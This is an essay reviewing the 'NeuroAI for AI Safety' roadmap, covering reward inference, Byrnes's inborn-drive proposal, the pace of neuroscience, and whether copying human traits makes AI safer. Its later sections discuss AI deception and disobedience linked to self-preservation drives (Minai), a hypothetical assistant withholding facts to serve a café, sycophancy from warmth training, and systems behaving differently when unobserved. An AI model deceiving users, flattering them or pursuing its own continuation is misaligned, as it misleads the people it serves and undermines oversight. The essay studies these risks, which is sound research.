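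Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to behaviour, as in the café example. The main problem is scale, because to test a candidate reward function, a program generally has to work out what an agent with those rewards would do in every relevant situation. A kitchen described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the method works only in small settings and on assumptions that probably don't hold. They mention writing reward functions as structured programs as one remedy, which would bring this work closer to the subject of Section 5.

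Their more original suggestion is to infer rewards from behaviour and brain activity together. Earlier studies generally inferred rewards from behaviour and only then compared the results with brain activity. Including dopamine signals in the inference could rule out some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. In the café example, this might help show how much the woman enjoyed her coffee, but it wouldn't show whether she knew about the other café. The method would also need better experiments, because most human studies of reward use simple gambling tasks that isolate one mechanism.

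The roadmap cites Jara-Ettinger's 2019 article, along with seven other works, when discussing how to infer rewards from behaviour and compare them with brain activity. The article is an odd fit because it is about how people understand each other. Its main lesson for this problem is that an observer has to infer beliefs along with rewards, but Mineault and colleagues don't take this up.

### Byrnes and the oldest drives

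"NeuroAI for AI Safety" contains no separate, detailed evaluation of drives with a long evolutionary history. The closest it comes is a summary of a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, about 96% of the brain by Byrnes's rough estimate, includes the neocortex and learns its contents from scratch during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genome and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

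Byrnes argues that an adult's learned values are too complicated to decode directly, and proposes that researchers instead work out the inborn circuits from which those values develop, especially those behind social and moral feelings, then edit them and build them into AI. This would avoid some of the difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning, since the circuits should be relatively simple. But it creates a new difficulty, because the same drives can produce very different adults depending on what they experience, and an AI system's experience would be unlike any child's.

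Mineault and colleagues call the proposal a valuable synthesis but don't evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with others in the roadmap. They note that it fits recent atlases of brain cells, which show that most of the genetic variety among cell types lies below the cortex, in regions that probably do the steering. They concede that the inborn rewards behind affection and social instincts are poorly understood.

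In 2025 Byrnes proposed two candidates for such rewards. A "sympathy reward" would help explain compassion, and an "approval reward" would help explain why people enforce norms and seek status. Both are theoretical, and neuroscientists would still have to find the circuits. The editing could also be hard, since the same approval reward that makes people follow norms may make them flatter others and compete for rank.

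## Reception and the main disagreements

Few people have responded to the roadmap in detail. Several papers cite it and one engineer has published a short assessment, but no known response specifically addresses the plan for cognitive architectures or the section on inferring rewards. Most of the relevant arguments are about the roadmap as a whole or about brain-inspired AI in general.

### Reviewers, citations and funders

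The eleven people who reviewed early drafts were probably among the roadmap's closest readers. Besides Boyden and Leike, they include the neuroscientists Bing Brunton, Grace Lindsay and Bence Ölveczky. Mineault and colleagues thank them for critical feedback but don't record what any of them said, so the list isn't evidence that they endorsed the roadmap.

The most substantial published assessment is one paragraph in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a paper by Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati. Minai praises the roadmap as detailed and insightful but finds methods such as embodied digital twins, foundation models of the brain and fine-tuning on large amounts of brain data "rather ambitious" for today's neuroscience and machine learning. Minai thinks such work is becoming feasible for fruit flies but would be prohibitively difficult for humans or even rodents.

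Cognitive architectures and reward inference are not among those examples. Minai would keep the roadmap's general aim but pursue it more abstractly. He would make AI agents enough like animals that they and people can understand each other, and teach them values in stages, as children learn them. This is closer to Section 5 than to brain simulation, though Minai doesn't make the connection.

Other mentions are less substantial. *BIRD* (2025) and *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) both cite the roadmap. They cover the structure of a model's internal representations and the match between language models and brains, which are closer to the roadmap's sections on sensory systems and brain data than to Section 5. RealKM's *Using neuroscience to help human knowledge contribute to AI safety* summarises the roadmap and reprints its table of proposals without criticism. It also misdescribes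 the premise by presenting human knowledge as the model for safe AI, whereas Mineault and colleagues mean humans themselves.

Safety has not become the main reason for combining neuroscience with AI, even among people who know the roadmap well. In April 2026, Zador, Fellous and colleagues set out a research programme in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop of about seventy people convened by the US National Science Foundation. Zador co-wrote the roadmap, Brunton reviewed it and Minai assessed it, but the new paper, which all three co-wrote, doesn't cite it. The paper focuses on AI's weaknesses in acting in the physical world, learning after deployment, and using energy and data efficiently. It has one paragraph on ethics and safety.

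The Foresight Institute funds similar work through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, which supports brain-aligned models, simplified brain emulations and neuroscience-based interpretability but does not mention the roadmap. One grantee works in Boyden's laboratory. Grants typically run from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, which would pay for a good deal of modelling and behavioural research but very little brain mapping. The institute is shifting the programme's focus and planned to fund only a few projects in its third-quarter round.

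### What the roadmap puts first

Mineault and colleagues end with five projects that they think a national laboratory, a dedicated non-profit or a start-up could carry out within seven years:

- better devices for recording from the brain, including electrodes that last and functional ultrasound
- large-scale recordings of animals and people behaving naturally
- detailed virtual animals, in environments that could later host an evolutionary curriculum
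- reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex
- foundation models that simulate neural activity across many species

Neither cognitive architectures nor reward inference is on the list, or on a second list of work suited to ordinary academic research, which covers robustness, interpretability tools and benchmarks for human-like representations. The natural recordings would help anyone trying to infer rewards, but the foundation models would simulate brain activity rather than behaviour or reasoning, so they are not the three that Section 5 proposes.

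Mineault and colleagues don't explain why their final recommendations leave out Section 5. Its programming language looks like the sort of tool a coordinated team should build. A funder who read only the recommendations would not learn that the plan exists, though the omission doesn't amount to a rejection.

Two later essays suggest that some co-authors rate reward inference more highly than its place on the list implies. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, draws on Byrnes and presents the brain's training signals as the area where neuroscience can still surprise AI researchers. *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) recommends that AI safety researchers study how a few biological wants keep control of a much larger cognitive system. The essays appear to be by Adam Marblestone and Zador respectively, so they show continuing interest within the team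 rather than outside support.

### Can neuroscience move fast enough?

In a summary of the roadmap for AI safety readers, the authors accept as justified the common criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to affect AI. Their own growth estimates support this criticism, especially when extended over the seven years they allow for the main projects.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in seven years |
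|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2.5 times |
| The same, at the rate the authors think funding could achieve | 2 years | 11 times |
| Neurons recorded at once by imaging | 1.6 years | 21 times |
| Computing power for AI | 6 to 10 months | 340 to 16,000 times |

The comparison is rough because a recorded neuron and a unit of computing power are not equally useful. Neuroscience can also grow more slowly than AI, provided it produces something developers can use before they build systems dangerous enough to need it.

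There is a strong case that the brain-simulation proposals would take too long. Experimenters have imaged up to a million of a mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons at once. If the imaging trend continued, covering the whole brain would take about ten more years, even assuming that they could see into its deepest parts. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) finds that no method can yet capture every spike from more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once. Zador and colleagues expect a coarse digital twin of a mouse brain to be feasible within five years, a primate twin in ten and a functional human one in twenty. They add that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic, and that some leaders in AI expect artificial general intelligence within a few years. If those leaders are right, a human twin would arrive far too late.

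The best reply is that the trend could change, because AI-driven reconstruction has already reduced the human labour needed to map neurons, and better AI should speed up more of the work. In August 2026 the roadmap's lead author compared a 2014 collection of forecasts about brain research with what had happened since, in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026). He concludes that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology, that projects to build research tools succeeded, and that turning neuroscience into practical applications is still hard. Making an AI system safer is a practical application, so his review supports the roadmap's emphasis on tools more than its hope of affecting AI in time.

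"NeuroAI for AI Safety" argues that better recording and modelling would help treat neurological disease even if AI safety gained little. This is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but it isn't much help to a funder choosing between this work and other AI safety research.

The objection applies less to Section 5, because most of its data would be behavioural. But recruiting and testing people takes time, and AI quickly caught up with people on the ARC tasks, so speed is a problem for this plan too.

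Fast progress would also have to reach AI developers, and the signs are mixed. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) describes a citation analysis that found a real and growing connection between the fields. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), published by the same outlet a day later, David Sussillo traces how the fields have diverged. Citations can increase even if neuroscience still has little influence on how companies build AI.

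In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, McCay (2026) previews a talk with Michael Bain and Avinash Singh for the Australian AI Safety Forum. They worry that better brain data could lead to AI that needs less data and energy, which would make regulation harder and let more companies and countries build frontier models. But they also cite the roadmap for the possibility that brain-inspired AI could be safer, and they leave the question open.

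A brain simulation good enough to improve safety is years away at best. Researchers could help settle the dispute sooner by testing whether any technique derived from brain data makes a current model measurably safer than an equally expensive technique that doesn't use such data. By the early 2030s, it should also be clear whether electrode recording has sped up as the authors hope and whether the mouse twin exists.

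### Are humans a good model?

Mineault and colleagues propose copying only selected human properties, in response to the objection that people are often cruel and biased. They think this is easiest when researchers copy the problem a brain solves or its method of solving it, rather than its physical machinery. They accept that some attempts could increase risk.

Baldi and Segerie, who don't cite the roadmap, give a reason to doubt that the useful properties are all in the brain. They point out that human intelligence has produced wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. In their account, a series of defences keeps it in check: inborn empathy, upbringing, explicit moral rules, other people's watchfulness, law and finally force. A copied brain mechanism could supply the empathy and perhaps make the upbringing easier, but it wouldn't supply courts or police. Many of these defences also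 work because people are roughly equal in strength and can't duplicate themselves, whereas an AI system can be copied quickly and exactly, flaws included.

This is a serious problem for anyone who would treat a human-like AI as safe by default, but less so for Mineault and colleagues, who present their proposals as parts of a safety effort. Baldi and Segerie themselves want designers to look for AI counterparts to inborn empathy, which is close to what Byrnes proposes.

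Minai raises a deeper difficulty in an argument about general intelligence rather than the roadmap. Minai argues that an agent needs autonomy, imagination and drives of its own, including self-preservation, to handle the real world, and that these same attributes would allow it to deceive and disobey. If so, engineers can't remove the capacity for deception and disobedience without also removing traits the agent needs. Minai therefore thinks we can expect, at most, behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. The analogy with hunger in The Transmitter has a similar limit, because hunger controls a clever animal in the service of the animal's own needs, while a safe AI system would have to stay responsive to someone else's.

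There is a little evidence on whether closely related mental traits can change independently in AI. In people, theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, compared three small language models with versions in which they had suppressed the effects of safety training. The altered models attributed much more consciousness and agency to themselves, but their theory-of-mind scores did not change significantly, so safety training had apparently reduced these self-attributions without affecting theory of mind.

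That is encouraging for selective copying, but the separation was incomplete, and safety training also had effects that nobody had a safety reason to want. The safety-trained models credited animals with less of a mind than a sample of 500 people did, and were less inclined to express belief in God. The study also concerns traits that training suppressed in a language model, and these may be easier to separate than traits copied from a brain.

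Researchers could settle this by building one chosen human property into an AI system, then checking which others come with it. They would have to include situations in which the system has unusual power or believes nobody is watching, since people's own restraint is least reliable then.

### Safer, or better at manipulation?

Theory of mind is one of the properties that Mineault and colleagues most want to copy, but it is also useful for deceiving people. Suppose the woman who walks past the near café asks an AI assistant for directions, and the assistant infers that she doesn't know the near café is open. A helpful assistant would tell her, but one working for the far café could make the same inference and keep quiet. Being better at inferring beliefs would make both assistants more effective.

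Minai makes the best case for the benefits. If people and AI agents had adequate theories of mind for each other, they could communicate and cooperate more easily, and the agents would be more likely to accept correction. Part of the case is that people would understand machines better, which would make deception easier to catch. The readable programs in Section 5 could help with that if they accurately describe what an AI system is doing. Better inference about users would also prevent some ordinary accidents where a system follows an instruction literally because it has misjudged what the person wanted.

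The opposing case requires only that some systems will have bad goals or bad owners. Zador and colleagues warn, in a single sentence, that systems built to model emotion or social cognition could manipulate users. Their warning is about NeuroAI generally, and Minai's warning about deception concerns any capable agent, so neither is a direct criticism of the roadmap. But theory of mind is a capability, so the concern is in some tension with the roadmap's preference for work that helps safety without greatly raising capabilities.

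In the study by Kim and colleagues, accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests changed by 2.4, −4.2 and 0.8 percentage points. Developers can therefore hope to make a model safer without making it socially inept. Someone who removes a model's safety training would also probably still have a model that is good at reading people. The researchers did not test deception or manipulation, and their models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger systems.

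They also cite Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Warmth is different from theory of mind, but a sycophantic model has to track what its user wants to hear, and the finding suggests that training for better social behaviour can make a model less honest.

The evidence so far suggests that theory of mind is neutral and that its effect depends on what the system is trying to do. This makes Section 5 and the search for prosocial rewards more dependent on each other than the roadmap's separate sections suggest. To test this directly, researchers could take two copies of one model and train only one to infer beliefs better. They would then measure how often each copy corrects a user's false belief when honesty serves its task, and how often each exploits the belief when deception serves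 its task. They would need to repeat the test as models grow, and to check whether people had become any better at predicting the model.
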